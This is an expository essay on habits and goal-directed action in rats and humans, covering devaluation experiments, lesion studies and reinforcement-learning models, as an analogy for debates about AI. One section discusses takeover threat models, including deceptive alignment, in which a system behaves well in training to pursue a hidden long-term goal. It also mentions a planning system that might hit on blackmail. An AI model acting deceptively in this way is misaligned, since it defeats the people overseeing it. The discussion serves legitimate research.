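# Habitual and goal-directed control in animals and humans as an analogy for AI

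## Habits, goal-directed actions and the argument about AI

Psychologists divide learned voluntary behaviour into habits and goal-directed actions. They based the distinction on experiments with animals, mostly rats, and later applied it to people. It has recently become part of arguments about what kind of artificial intelligence (AI) machine learning is likely to produce.

In the standard illustration, a rat learns to press a lever for sugar. Once it presses reliably, the experimenters feed it sugar with no lever present, then give it lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea, so the rat comes to dislike sugar. They return it to the lever, deliver no more sugar, and count the presses. *Investigating habits*, a review of the field's methods, describes an early experiment of this kind by the psychologist Adams.

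If the rat now stops pressing the lever, its pressing was a goal-directed action, which an agent chooses because it expects the action to cause an outcome it currently values. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for such actions: the behaviour must reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the outcome must be desirable at the moment of choice. If the rat keeps pressing for a food it would refuse to eat, its pressing was a habit, which a situation triggers because of past repetition or reward and which does not adjust when its outcome loses value.

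Rats show both habitual and goal-directed behaviour, depending largely on how long they have practised. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) summarises experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed less after the sugar treatment, while extensively trained rats (with, say, fifteen sessions rather than four) kept pressing. People also do both. Someone who has just moved house can plan a new route home from work, but will still take the old turning when distracted by a friend talking in the passenger seat.

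This sense of "habit" is narrower than the everyday one, and it doesn't imply stupidity. A person walking home out of habit still turns at the correct corner, and the habit formed because turning there used to get them home. Some researchers doubt that indifference to the outcome belongs in the definition. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, found that a cue stopped prompting a response once the reward it stood for became worthless, although many psychologists had treated such cue-driven responses as habitual.

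### The lever in numbers

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn by trial and error which actions lead to good results, has more exact terms for the contrast. A reward is a number for how good the immediate result of an action is. A policy is any mapping from an agent's situation to its action, however the agent arrives at it. The rat's policy might consist of one rule, "when in front of the lever, press".

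One way is to keep a stored value for each action, a running estimate of how much reward the action brings. Suppose that sugar is worth 1 to the healthy rat, that nothing is worth 0, and that every press delivers sugar. After each press the rat compares the reward with its stored value and moves the stored value halfway towards it:

new value = old value + ½ × (reward − old value)

The value of pressing starts at 0, rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. This is model-free learning, which updates stored action values or action tendencies from past reward without predicting what each action leads to.

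Now the rat falls ill, and the value of sugar drops to −1. The rule updates the value of pressing only when the rat presses, and the illness happened away from the lever, so the stored value of pressing is still 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the rat presses. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, draw the lever task with the same stored 1 and explain that it stays unchanged because it has no connection to the particular food that produced it. The rat couldn't correct the value by thinking about it either. As Drummond and Niv point out, a stored value is a single sum over everything that followed the action in the past, and the learner keeps no record of what each outcome contributed.

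The other way is to keep a world model, a learned record of which results follow which actions and what those results are worth. For the lever, it needs two entries, the chance that a press brings sugar and the value of sugar. Before the illness, the planner multiplies 1 by 1 and gets 1. Afterwards, it multiplies 1 by −1, gets −1, and stops without pressing again. If only half of all presses brought sugar, the result would be −0.5, still worse than doing nothing. This is called model-based control, which means choosing an action by using a learned model of the world to predict and evaluate its consequences.

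The same arithmetic shows why the experimenters withhold the sugar during the test. If presses still delivered it, a sick rat's stored value would fall from 1 to 0 after one press and to −0.5 after two, and habitual and goal-directed rats would soon look alike. Without sugar, the reward is 0 and the stored value falls to 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, whether or not the rat had been ill. Any difference between the sick and healthy rats must therefore come from something the sick rats know about sugar.

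Daw and colleagues proposed that model-free learning produces habits and model-based control produces goal-directed actions, with the brain switching between them according to which is more reliable at the time. This is a theory about mechanism, since "model-free" describes a calculation inside an animal and "habit" describes what the animal does in a test. Dolan and Dayan treat model-free and model-based control as two ends of a spectrum.

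### The heuristic-policy objection

The best-known arguments that AI could take control from humans concern systems at the planning end. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, identifies two assumptions behind these arguments. The first is that a policy acquires preferences over outcomes in training, and that these preferences stay fixed across situations and reach beyond the training episode. The second is that the policy then selects its actions by planning for those outcomes. Deceptive alignment, one of the scenarios the essay examines, depends on both assumptions. In this scenario, a system behaves well during training only because doing so serves a different, long-term goal. The system has to value the same outcome throughout, work out that misbehaving now would prevent that outcome, and change its conduct when circumstances change. A habitual agent that presses levers only because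 it has stored a value of 1 for that action cannot do these things.

This is the basis for the objection that arguments assuming outcome-seeking AI fail because they describe a kind of system that training does not produce. Deep learning trains large neural networks by making many small adjustments. According to the objection, this produces heuristic policies, which apply learned rules that work in familiar situations, without searching over outcomes.

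Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates what a heuristic policy might be with a household machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". The machine could tidy a house dependably. Grace would not expect it to discover strange new ways to tidy the house, or to pursue tidiness reliably in novel circumstances, because no process in it searches for ways to make the house tidy. Grace guessed that machine learning in 2022 produced something closer to this than to a maximiser, but noted that the systems of that time were not the ones anybody was worried about. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue more generally that an AI learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", and that a goal is a label observers may or may not attach to the resulting behaviour.

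Even if its premise is true, the objection does not rule out all harm, because a reflex machine can, for instance, carry out a bad routine on a large scale. But it cannot invent a new way to reach an outcome when the old one is blocked, and the takeover arguments depend on that ability.

Both sides cite humans as a precedent. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use humans to argue against the objection. Evolution selected organisms for reproductive success and mostly produced bundles of heuristics, such as plants, but it also produced human brains, which pursue goals. Those goals differ enough from reproductive success that people build computers and decide not to have children. So a process that selects only for performance can produce a planner, although Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative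 analogy and only "to some extent" an existence proof.

Advocates of shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, base this objection on humans. They hold that human values are sets of context-triggered heuristics that reward builds up over a lifetime. For example, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, then to look for it. *Shard theory: is it true for humans* notes that the same might apply to AI, since developers often train it by reinforcement too. The interview podcast AXRP (2023) described the choice as one between "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

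Hubinger and colleagues compare AI training to evolution over many generations, whereas Pope and Turner, on the other side of the argument, compare it to learning within one lifetime.

### Value, world models and search

Sensitivity to the value of an outcome, use of a world model and search over plans are separate properties, and a system can have any of them and lack another. Much of this debate nonetheless groups habit with model-free learning and the absence of search, and goal-directed action with world models and planning.

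An animal can be sensitive to value without having a world model. A rat could have two stored values for pressing a lever, one learned by trial and error while hungry and the other while full. Once fed, it would stop pressing immediately because it would use the value for being full, without predicting what pressing would bring. (It would fail the lithium test, since it has no stored value for pressing when sugar disgusts it.) Careful experiments can rule out this explanation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice drank liquid food for 45 minutes before each test, either in the flavour they had earned by pressing a lever or in another flavour. They drank similar amounts of each, yet after limited training they pressed less when they had just had the earned flavour. If their pressing had depended only on how full they were, they would have pressed equally in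 both tests.

A neural network that receives a description of its current goal as part of its input can use the same shortcut. If it has been trained on enough different goals, it may respond sensibly to a new one without forecasting the consequences of its actions. An observer who changes the goal and sees the behaviour change to suit it therefore learns little about the mechanism.

Flexible movement is even weaker evidence of goal-directed control. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes a rat that learns to press a lever from three steps away and is then placed six steps away. If the rat walks all six steps, rather than walking three and pawing the air, the essay counts its behavior as directed at something. But a rat might walk to the lever from any distance and still press it out of habit, even when the sugar it earns makes it sick.

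An agent can have a world model without searching over plans. Suppose the stored-value rat has a world model but uses it only overnight. Each time the rat simulates a press, the model predicts sugar, which is now worth −1, and the usual rule lowers the stored value, first from 1 to 0 and then to −0.5. In the morning the rat consults its stored value and stays away from the lever. It passes the devaluation test without comparing any plans at the moment of choice. Dyna, a reinforcement learning design that Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, works this way. Computer scientists also call the overnight rehearsal "planning", which adds to the confusion.

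An agent that searches with an accurate world model can also fail to respond to changes in an outcome's value. Chess players, in Drummond and Niv's example, look a few moves ahead and then judge the position by rules of thumb such as control of the centre. A rat that must press a lever and then pull a chain to get sugar could do something similar. It looks one step ahead, correctly predicts that pressing the lever will make the chain work, and uses the stored value of that situation, which is 1. The illness did not change that value, so the rat still presses for sugar it no longer wants.

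A system can also search over plans with hardly any forecasting. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the odds that each would lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The system is searching for the best result on an explicit objective, but the classifier has only learned which features marked risky plans in past records, and no part of the system has to work out what would happen to the patient. With enough proposals, Belrose and Pope expect the winning plan to be something absurd, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but not a plan to blackmail the administration into cancelling surgery. This is a thought experiment, and its result depends on the narrow classifier. A scorer that forecast consequences might rank the blackmail plan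 differently.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. They insist that behaviour alone does not settle whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. The devaluation test, by contrast, is used to infer the mechanism from behaviour. Finding a search routine inside a network would therefore answer a different question from the one the rat experiments were designed to answer. It might not settle the safety question either, because Hubinger and colleagues leave open, in a footnote, whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives that worry them.

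## From puzzle boxes to the outcome devaluation test, 1898 to 2005

Psychologists devised the devaluation test to settle an old disagreement about whether an animal rewarded for a behaviour learns only to repeat the behaviour in that situation, or also learns what the behaviour leads to.

The first view goes back to Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who shut hungry cats in wooden crates with food outside. A cat could open the door with an action such as pulling a wire loop or stepping on a treadle. At first it clawed and bit at everything until it opened the door by accident. The escape times, which Thorndike published in 1898, shortened gradually over many trials, without the sudden drop one would expect if the cat had understood how the door opened.

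Thorndike's explanation became known as the law of effect: a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and the response the animal has just made in it. Perez and Dickinson (2019) explain in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* that, on this theory, the animal discards all information about the outcome once the outcome has strengthened the connection. A trained cat would therefore pull the loop because it is in the crate, and would have no record that fish comes next.

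John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, left reward out of his theory of learning. The textbook chapter *The Basic Findings In Instrumental/Operant Conditioning* outlines his view that a response becomes more likely the more often and the more recently the animal has made it in the same situation. The modern definition of habit covers both past repetition and past reward.

In the 1940s Clark Hull turned stimulus-response theory into equations. Each rewarded repetition adds to a habit's strength, by less and less as the strength nears a ceiling, and the animal's needs then multiply the result:

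tendency to respond = habit strength × drive

In Hull's theory, a rat's tendency to press a lever is the strength of its habit multiplied by its drive. If the habit has a strength of 0.8 and drive falls from 1 when the rat is hungry to 0.25 after a meal, the tendency falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The rat therefore presses less when it is full, even though it knows nothing about what the lever produces. But because drive multiplies all habits alike, Hull's rat cannot lose interest in a lever that earns sugar while keeping its interest in one that earns grain. Later experimenters made use of this limitation.

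### Tolman's rats

Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that rats learn the layout of their surroundings. In an experiment he and Charles Honzik published in 1930, hungry rats went once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points, each offering a way forward and a dead end. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food for ten days and did about as badly as the second. From the eleventh day, it found food at the end. By the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, the third group made about as few errors as the first.

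Tolman called this latent learning. The rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no reason to use it until food appeared. Under the law of effect, nothing should have strengthened the correct turns before day eleven. Tolman later called what the rats had learned a cognitive map. In Drummond and Niv's summary, such a map links an action to its outcome, and the link depends on the action causing the outcome.

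The maze results did not end the argument, because a defender of Hull could suppose that release from the maze had been a small reward, enough to build weak habits. Hull later added a multiplier for reward size to his theory, so a proper meal could bring those habits out all at once. The rats had also eaten in the maze before they changed their behaviour, so the food could have acted on their habits directly. A better experiment would change the outcome's value in a separate setting, then observe the animal before it experienced any new reward or disappointment.

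### Devaluing the outcome

Outcome devaluation meets both requirements. Experimenters usually train the animal with two foods, one that it earns by pressing the lever and one that arrives whatever it does. They then take the lever away and make one of the foods worthless, either by pairing it with illness, as in the lithium experiment, or by letting the animal eat its fill of it. Satiety wears off, unlike an aversion from illness, so the experimenters can test the same animal twice, once when it is full of the food it pressed for and once when it is full of the other.

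The lever has to be absent at this stage. If the rat felt sick while pressing, the sickness could weaken the habit as a punishment would, and a later drop in pressing wouldn't show whether the rat knew what pressing earned. The experimenters also offer the food again and measure how much the rat eats, because continued pressing is evidence of a habit only if the rat no longer wants the food.

The experimenters then return the lever, but pressing it delivers no food. Withholding food matters in practice as well as in the calculation of stored values. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that even extensively trained rats soon stop pressing if each press delivers the devalued food.

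Early attempts to show that devaluation reduces responding all failed. In three studies between 1974 and 1980 that Perez and Dickinson cite, rats kept pressing after devaluation, as Thorndike would have predicted. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the first success. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food, sugar or grain pellets, and received the other kind free. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated strictly within each session. With the lever removed, the experimental group then learned an aversion to the food it had earned, while the control group learned an aversion to the free food. When the lever returned, the experimental group pressed less than the control group in both experiments.

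The control group makes this result convincing. Both groups had been ill and both now disliked a food they knew from the same training, so neither general malaise nor a dislike of the apparatus could explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson also ruled out a weaker aversion to the free food, using further tests in which the rats had to learn to press again. The two groups differed only in whether pressing had produced the food they disliked. According to the law of effect, this should have made no difference, because each rat's food had been good when it strengthened the response.

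### Practice and the reward schedule

In experiments published in 1982, Adams then varied the amount of practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls. The same procedure thus gave Tolman's result early in training and Thorndike's later.

Several laboratories have replicated this overtraining effect, but it is unreliable. Perez and Dickinson cite a case in which rats remained sensitive to devaluation through 20 sessions, even on a reward schedule that normally favours habits. Experimenters have had particular trouble producing the effect in people.

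Dickinson argued in 1985 that a habit forms when the animal no longer experiences a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets, rather than from repetition itself. A novice rat presses at an uneven rate and gets more food when it presses more, but a practised rat presses at a steady rate and so rarely finds out what happens when it presses less.

This idea also explains why the studies of the 1970s failed. They had all used interval schedules, in which a pellet becomes available after some time has passed and is delivered at the next press. Perez and Dickinson compare this to nectar, which a flower slowly replaces after an insect drinks it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of delivering a pellet, however long ago the last one came.

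Suppose that on a ratio schedule one press in ten pays. A rat that presses 10 times a minute gets 1 pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 30 times gets 3. Now suppose that on an interval schedule a new pellet becomes available, on average, one minute after the rat collects the last one. A rat that presses B times a minute at random moments waits one minute for the pellet and then a further 1/B minutes until its next press, which gives

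pellets per minute = B ÷ (B + 1)

At 10 presses a minute this comes to 0.91 pellets, and at 30 presses to 0.97, so pressing three times as fast brings about 6 per cent more food. The rat's pressing causes the pellets, since none would arrive without it, but the rat sees hardly any connection between how fast it presses and how much food it gets.

Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules directly in 1983. When each press had the same chance of producing food on both schedules, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. The result was the same when they matched the number of pellets per minute instead. In a later experiment by Reed that Perez and Dickinson describe, people pressed a space bar in a pretend investment game. With the chance of a payout again matched, they judged the bar to be more effective at causing payouts on a ratio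 schedule than on an interval schedule.

The reinforcement-learning account of the two modes has trouble explaining these results. A stored value tracks the average reward per press, which the matching had made equal across the schedules. A simple planner that multiplies the chance of food by its worth would have the same trouble. Perez and Dickinson conclude that reinforcement learning needs significant changes before it can distinguish the schedules, and propose that goal-directed control depends on the rate correlation itself.

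In the 1983 data, devaluation reduced the ratio-trained rats' lever pressing to roughly the rate of the interval-trained rats. Perez and Dickinson interpret the remaining pressing as habit, equally strong in both groups, and think goal-directed control added to it only in the ratio group. If they are right, habit and goal-directed control can both contribute to a single lever press.

Interval schedules also differ from ratio schedules in rewarding pauses, because the longer a rat waits, the more likely its next press is to earn food. Kosaki and Dickinson found evidence against pausing as the explanation. They trained rats on interval schedules with two levers, one for grain and one for sugar solution. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation even when tested with only one lever. Rats trained on the same schedule with a single lever, and given the other food for free, did not remain sensitive,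 although both groups had been rewarded for pausing. The correlation account fits better, since a rat that moves between two levers keeps varying how much it presses each.

### Belief and desire

In 1990 Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes put the two criteria for goal-directed action in philosophical terms, as a belief that the behaviour causes the outcome and a desire for that outcome. Devaluation manipulates the desire, so showing that an action meets both criteria also requires an experiment that manipulates the belief.

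Some behaviour looks purposeful but does not depend on a belief that the action produces the outcome. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at it. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the bird pecked. The pecking died out, so the signal led to food again, and this food brought the pecking back. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed pecking produced food, it would have had the least reason to resume just after getting food without pecking.

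Contingency degradation is the corresponding test for lever pressing. The animal still gets food, but now gets it whether or not it presses. Hammond introduced a version for rats in 1980. The first press in any second produced food with a fixed probability, and Hammond could also set the probability of free food at the end of a second without a press. When he made the two probabilities equal, the rats largely stopped pressing.

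Hammond's result has other possible explanations. The free food meant more food overall, so the rats may have been too busy eating to press. A model-free learner would also press less, since it would learn from experience that waiting brings as much reward as pressing. In 1998 Balleine and Dickinson therefore varied which food was free. Their rats had learned to press for one food, with a 5 per cent chance of getting it per press. Now each second without a press also had a 5 per cent chance of bringing food. For some rats the free food was the one they had been pressing for, and for others it was different. The second group pressed more. Time spent eating cannot explain this, nor can a running total of reward if the rats liked both foods equally. The rats seem to have learned which food the lever produced.

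Failing one of these tests is harder to interpret than passing it. Heyes and Dickinson concede that when behaviour doesn't change, the experimenter may have altered the wrong thing. A rat that presses for sugar water, for example, will press differently when thirsty than when hungry only if it has drunk sugar water while thirsty before. Until then it hasn't learned what the drink is worth when it is thirsty, and an experimenter who hadn't given it that experience would wrongly conclude that its pressing was not goal-directed.

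The same problem affects some of the evidence on overtraining. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, a set of rat experiments from 1995, used a change in hunger instead of illness. Moderately trained rats pressed less when they were no longer hungry, provided they had already eaten the pellets in that state. Extensively trained rats did not press less, which looks like habit. But a second experiment traced the difference to how often the rats had eaten the pellets while hungry, not to how much they had pressed. In a third, extensively trained rats also pressed less once they had eaten the pellets more often while sated. At least some of their apparent habit was therefore a well-established desire for the pellets that took more experience to change.

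Some theorists want to drop the terms "belief" and "desire". *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, objects that criteria based on them bring in unnecessary theoretical assumptions. Heyes and Dickinson insisted on strict criteria because evolution has fitted animals to their surroundings, so in natural conditions their behaviour looks rational whatever produces it. An observer can tell a belief from a reflex only when the usual relation between action and result no longer holds. Researchers who now run devaluation tests on AI agents rely on the same reasoning.

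### Damaging one system and sparing the other

By the late 1990s psychologists could produce either habitual or goal-directed behaviour in rats more or less at will. Several groups destroyed small areas of rats' brains to find out whether the brain has separate systems for each.

Killcross and Coutureau (2003), whose results Drummond and Niv reproduce, studied two neighbouring parts of the rat medial prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic and the infralimbic. Before training, they damaged one of these areas in some rats and performed sham surgery, which left the brain intact, on others. Each rat then learned to press a lever in two chambers. It earned about 500 rewards over 20 sessions in one chamber, and 50 rewards of a different food over 5 sessions in the other. Before each test, the rat had an hour to eat as much as it liked of one of the foods. The experimenters compared how much it pressed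 for a food after eating that food with how much it pressed for the same food after eating the other.

| | After 50 rewards | After 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery | Pressed less for the devalued food | No difference |
| Prelimbic damage | No difference | No difference |
| Infralimbic damage | Pressed less for the devalued food | Pressed less for the devalued food |

The intact rats showed the overtraining effect. Rats without a working prelimbic cortex behaved habitually from the start, and rats without a working infralimbic cortex stayed goal-directed after ten times as many rewards. Rats in all three groups visited the food tray less often when they were full of the food it delivered. The overtrained intact rats had therefore detected the change in value, but it had no effect on their pressing.

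The striatum, deeper in the brain, shows a similar division. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats on interval schedules, which normally produce habits, and then made sugar repellent to them with lithium. Rats with sham surgery and rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum (the upper, outer part) lost their appetite for sugar to a similar degree, but the sham group still kept pressing while the dorsolateral group pressed less. In a second experiment, damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the midline, had no such effect. According to Drummond and Niv, blocking the chemical messenger dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum during training has a similar effect to damaging it.

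Yin and colleagues could not tell from this what the dorsomedial striatum does, because even intact rats were habitual on their schedule, so the damage had no goal-directed control to remove. In work published in 2005, they used training that leaves intact rats goal-directed. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum made these rats less sensitive both to the value of the outcome and to whether their pressing caused it. Balleine and Dezfouli list the prelimbic cortex and part of the thalamus as areas where damage has the same effect.

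Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage in one place removes one capacity and spares another, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. It is much stronger evidence than the effect of a single lesion because it rules out the explanation that adjusting to a new value is the harder task and any brain injury makes hard tasks harder. That could explain the effect of prelimbic damage, but not why rats with infralimbic or dorsolateral damage adjusted when healthy rats did not. Sensitivity and insensitivity to the outcome must therefore each depend on tissue that the other does not need.

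Killcross and Coutureau's results do not show that goal-directed control is located in the prelimbic cortex, or habits in the infralimbic. Tran-Tu-Yen, Marchand and colleagues (2009), in *Transient role of the rat prelimbic cortex in goal-directed behaviour*, concluded that the prelimbic area is involved only temporarily. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, found that rats with medial prefrontal damage could still adjust their behaviour when its consequences changed. Killcross and Coutureau also operated before training, so their rats with infralimbic damage may never have formed a habit, or may have formed one that couldn't take over from goal-directed control.

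Balleine and Dezfouli raise a more basic difficulty. Experimenters infer a habit from the lack of a difference between two groups, but confused or forgetful rats would produce the same result. A rat with prelimbic damage might therefore have a faulty goal-directed system and no stronger habits than before. The dorsolateral result is safer because rats with that damage passed the test, but speed could also explain it. Habitual responses are quick, and if the dorsolateral striatum normally launches them before the rat has evaluated the outcome, removing it may give the slower evaluation time to finish.

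Nor do the lesions show that a goal-directed rat searches over plans, since an animal can pass the devaluation test without doing so.

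## Two controllers in the brain and how it chooses between them, 2005 to 2017

The lesion studies suggested that habits and goal-directed actions depend on different brain tissue, but they did not show what each part of the brain computes, or what happens when the two kinds of control favour different actions. In 2005, Daw and colleagues proposed an answer to both questions. They attributed habits to model-free learning in the dorsolateral striatum, and goal-directed actions to model-based control in a circuit around the prefrontal cortex, probably including the dorsomedial striatum. Arbitration is the process that determines how much habit and planning each control behaviour at a given moment.

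In Daw and colleagues' theory, both controllers pursue the same rewards and differ only in how they estimate which action will bring the most. Some economists, by contrast, had described impulsive or emotional responses as interfering with a rational planner.

### Two ways to estimate a value

A rat in a lever experiment must press a lever to drop a pellet into a tray, then go to the tray to eat. Food never directly follows the press, so a learner that credited each action only with its immediate reward would never learn to press.

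Temporal-difference learning, a standard model-free method, solves this by counting the value of the next situation as if it were part of the reward. After each action the learner computes a prediction error, written δ, and uses it to correct the stored value:

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × δ

Here s is the current situation and a is the action taken in it. Q(s, a) is the stored value of that action in that situation, and r is the reward that follows immediately. The next situation is s′, and a′ is the action the learner takes there. If the trial ends, Q(s′, a′) is 0. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single error moves the stored value. (For longer tasks, theorists usually multiply Q(s′, a′) by a number slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.)

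Suppose α is ½, food is worth 1 and both stored values start at 0. On the first trial the value of pressing stays at 0, because going to the tray still has a value of 0, but eating raises the value of going to the tray to 0.5. On the second trial the value of pressing rises to 0.25, and on the third to 0.5. The value of pressing therefore starts to rise one trial later than the value of going to the tray, and then grows gradually.

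A planner works from a world model instead. It stores T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and R(s′), the value of each situation in which a trial can end. It then computes

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum Σ covers every situation that might come next, and "max" selects the best action available there. Where s′ ends the trial, R(s′) replaces the last term. The planner must value going to the tray before it can value a press, so it must search forwards through a branching tree of possible events. If it has learned that a press brings a pellet and that going to the tray brings food, it values pressing at 1 straight away.

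The planner therefore makes better use of each experience, but it has to repeat the search whenever it chooses. The model-free learner needs many more experiences, but can then look up the answer.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

Neuroscientists seemed to have found δ in the brain, which supported the model-free half of the theory. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague described the activity of dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrains of macaques. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived, did not change their firing when a fully expected one arrived, and fired less when an expected one failed to appear.

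These neurons also responded to cues that predicted reward, as the equation requires. Suppose a monkey has learned that a light means juice worth 1. When the light comes on without warning, δ is 0 + 1 − 0, or 1. When the juice arrives, δ is 1 − 1, or 0. If it doesn't arrive, δ is 0 − 1, or −1.

Steinberg and colleagues tested in rats whether the firing causes learning, which a match of this kind does not show. They used an effect called blocking. A rat that already knows that one cue predicts a reward learns little about a second cue presented with it, because the reward is no longer a surprise and δ is close to 0. When the experimenters stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the second cue. Other experimenters found that inhibiting dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative prediction error.

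However, prediction errors could also train a world model, which weakens this evidence for a separate model-free controller. In the three rat experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine neurons while the animals were learning which events followed which. The rats associated the cues with the particular events that came next, which is the kind of knowledge a planner needs, but the cues did not gain value of their own. Dudhabhate and Costa add that dopamine neurons projecting to different regions behave differently, and that many do not signal reward prediction errors. Daw and colleagues had themselves described dopamine's role in planning as "wholly unresolved".

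### Relying on the more certain controller

In Daw and colleagues' theory, each controller keeps a probability distribution over an action's true value, and the brain uses the value from the more certain controller, the one whose distribution has the smaller variance. This uncertainty is different from risk. A rat that knows a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time is certain of the value of pressing it, even though it can't predict the outcome of any one press.

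Both controllers start with no knowledge, and both gradually discount old evidence because the world may change, so their estimates never become fully certain. The planner's estimates are more certain early on because it extracts more from each experience. But Daw and colleagues also assumed that every step of a search adds some error, as each step of a long sum done in the head can, while looking up a stored value adds almost none. With enough practice, the model-free estimate of a press therefore becomes more certain than the planner's, and the simulated rat stops responding to devaluation.

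The same calculation gives two exceptions. Going to the tray is only one step from food, so planning it takes little search, and the simulated rat keeps planning it even after long training. The simulated rat also keeps planning when it has two levers that earn two foods, because it has less recent experience of each action. Real rats behave similarly in both cases, but the evidence about the tray is weak because, in the experiment Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only when the intact rats were pooled with two brain-damaged groups.

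Dickinson explains the two-lever result differently, proposing that rats with two levers keep experiencing a correlation between pressing and food. Daw and colleagues' theory also depends heavily on a search error that they assumed and did not measure. In their simulations, this error shifts control of the lever from planning to habit.

Daw and colleagues made a prediction that could distinguish their theory from the standard one. On the standard view, rats must taste a food while sated to learn what it is worth in that state. They suggested instead that tasting makes the planner more certain, so that it can take over from the habit system. If so, rats whose habit system experimenters have disabled should not need to taste the food while sated.

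### Weighing information against time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, objected to leaving time out of explanations of how the brain chooses between the two controllers. Rats learning a T-shaped maze often stop at the junction and turn their heads from one arm to the other before choosing, and they do this much less after long training. If the rat is planning during the pause, it is using time it could have spent collecting food.

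In Keramati and colleagues' theory, the brain plans only when better information is worth more than the time it takes to get. Information is worth something only if it would change the choice. There are two ways this can happen: the action that looks best may turn out to be worse than the runner-up, or another action may turn out to be better than the favourite. In each case the gain is the difference between the action the animal would now choose and the one it would otherwise have chosen. The value of perfect information, VPI, is the average of that gain over all the true values the habit system considers possible. The animal plans if

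VPI > R × τ

where R is the average reward it has lately been earning per second and τ is the number of seconds that planning takes.

Suppose a rat's stored values are 0.6 for pressing and 0.4 for grooming, but as far as the rat knows, pressing is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.9. If the true value is 0.9, finding out wouldn't change its choice. If it is 0.3, the rat would groom instead and gain 0.1. The value of perfect information (VPI) is therefore half of 0.1, or 0.05. If planning takes two seconds and the rat normally earns 0.02 a second, planning forgoes 0.04, so the rat should plan. If it normally earns 0.05 a second, planning forgoes 0.1, so it should press out of habit. After more practice, the rat may know that pressing is worth either 0.5 or 0.7. Both are better than grooming, so the VPI is 0 and planning isn't worthwhile at any reward rate.

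Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation after 40 training trials and after 240. The simulated rat changed its behaviour at once in the first case but not in the second, where it had stopped deliberating after about 100 trials. It started deliberating again later in the test because, with no food arriving, the average reward fell towards zero, and so it lost less reward by taking time to deliberate.

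The theory makes a different prediction from Daw and colleagues' for a rat with two levers. If the two foods are equally good, the rat can never be sure which lever is better, so information stays valuable and the rat keeps planning. If one food is much better, the choice soon becomes obvious and habit takes over. In Daw and colleagues' uncertainty theory, the relative worth of the foods does not affect this shift. The rat experiment that Keramati and colleagues reproduced used equally attractive foods, so it could not be used to choose between the two theories.

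Their theory also accounts for some human reaction times. People take longer to respond when they are learning a rule, speed up once they have learned it, and slow down again when the experimenter reverses it. The fit is imperfect, since simulated thinking time rises linearly with the number of options, while people's rises logarithmically. A bigger weakness is the assumption that planning gives perfect information. Keramati and colleagues concede that telling a person how a task works makes their planning more accurate, but that the arbitrator cannot take account of this because it uses only the stored values.

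### The two-step task

Devaluation tests show which mode is in control only at the end of training. To measure both modes in people throughout an experiment, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) used the two-step task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. People make choices in two stages, and the task is designed so that those choices show whether they use model-free or model-based control.

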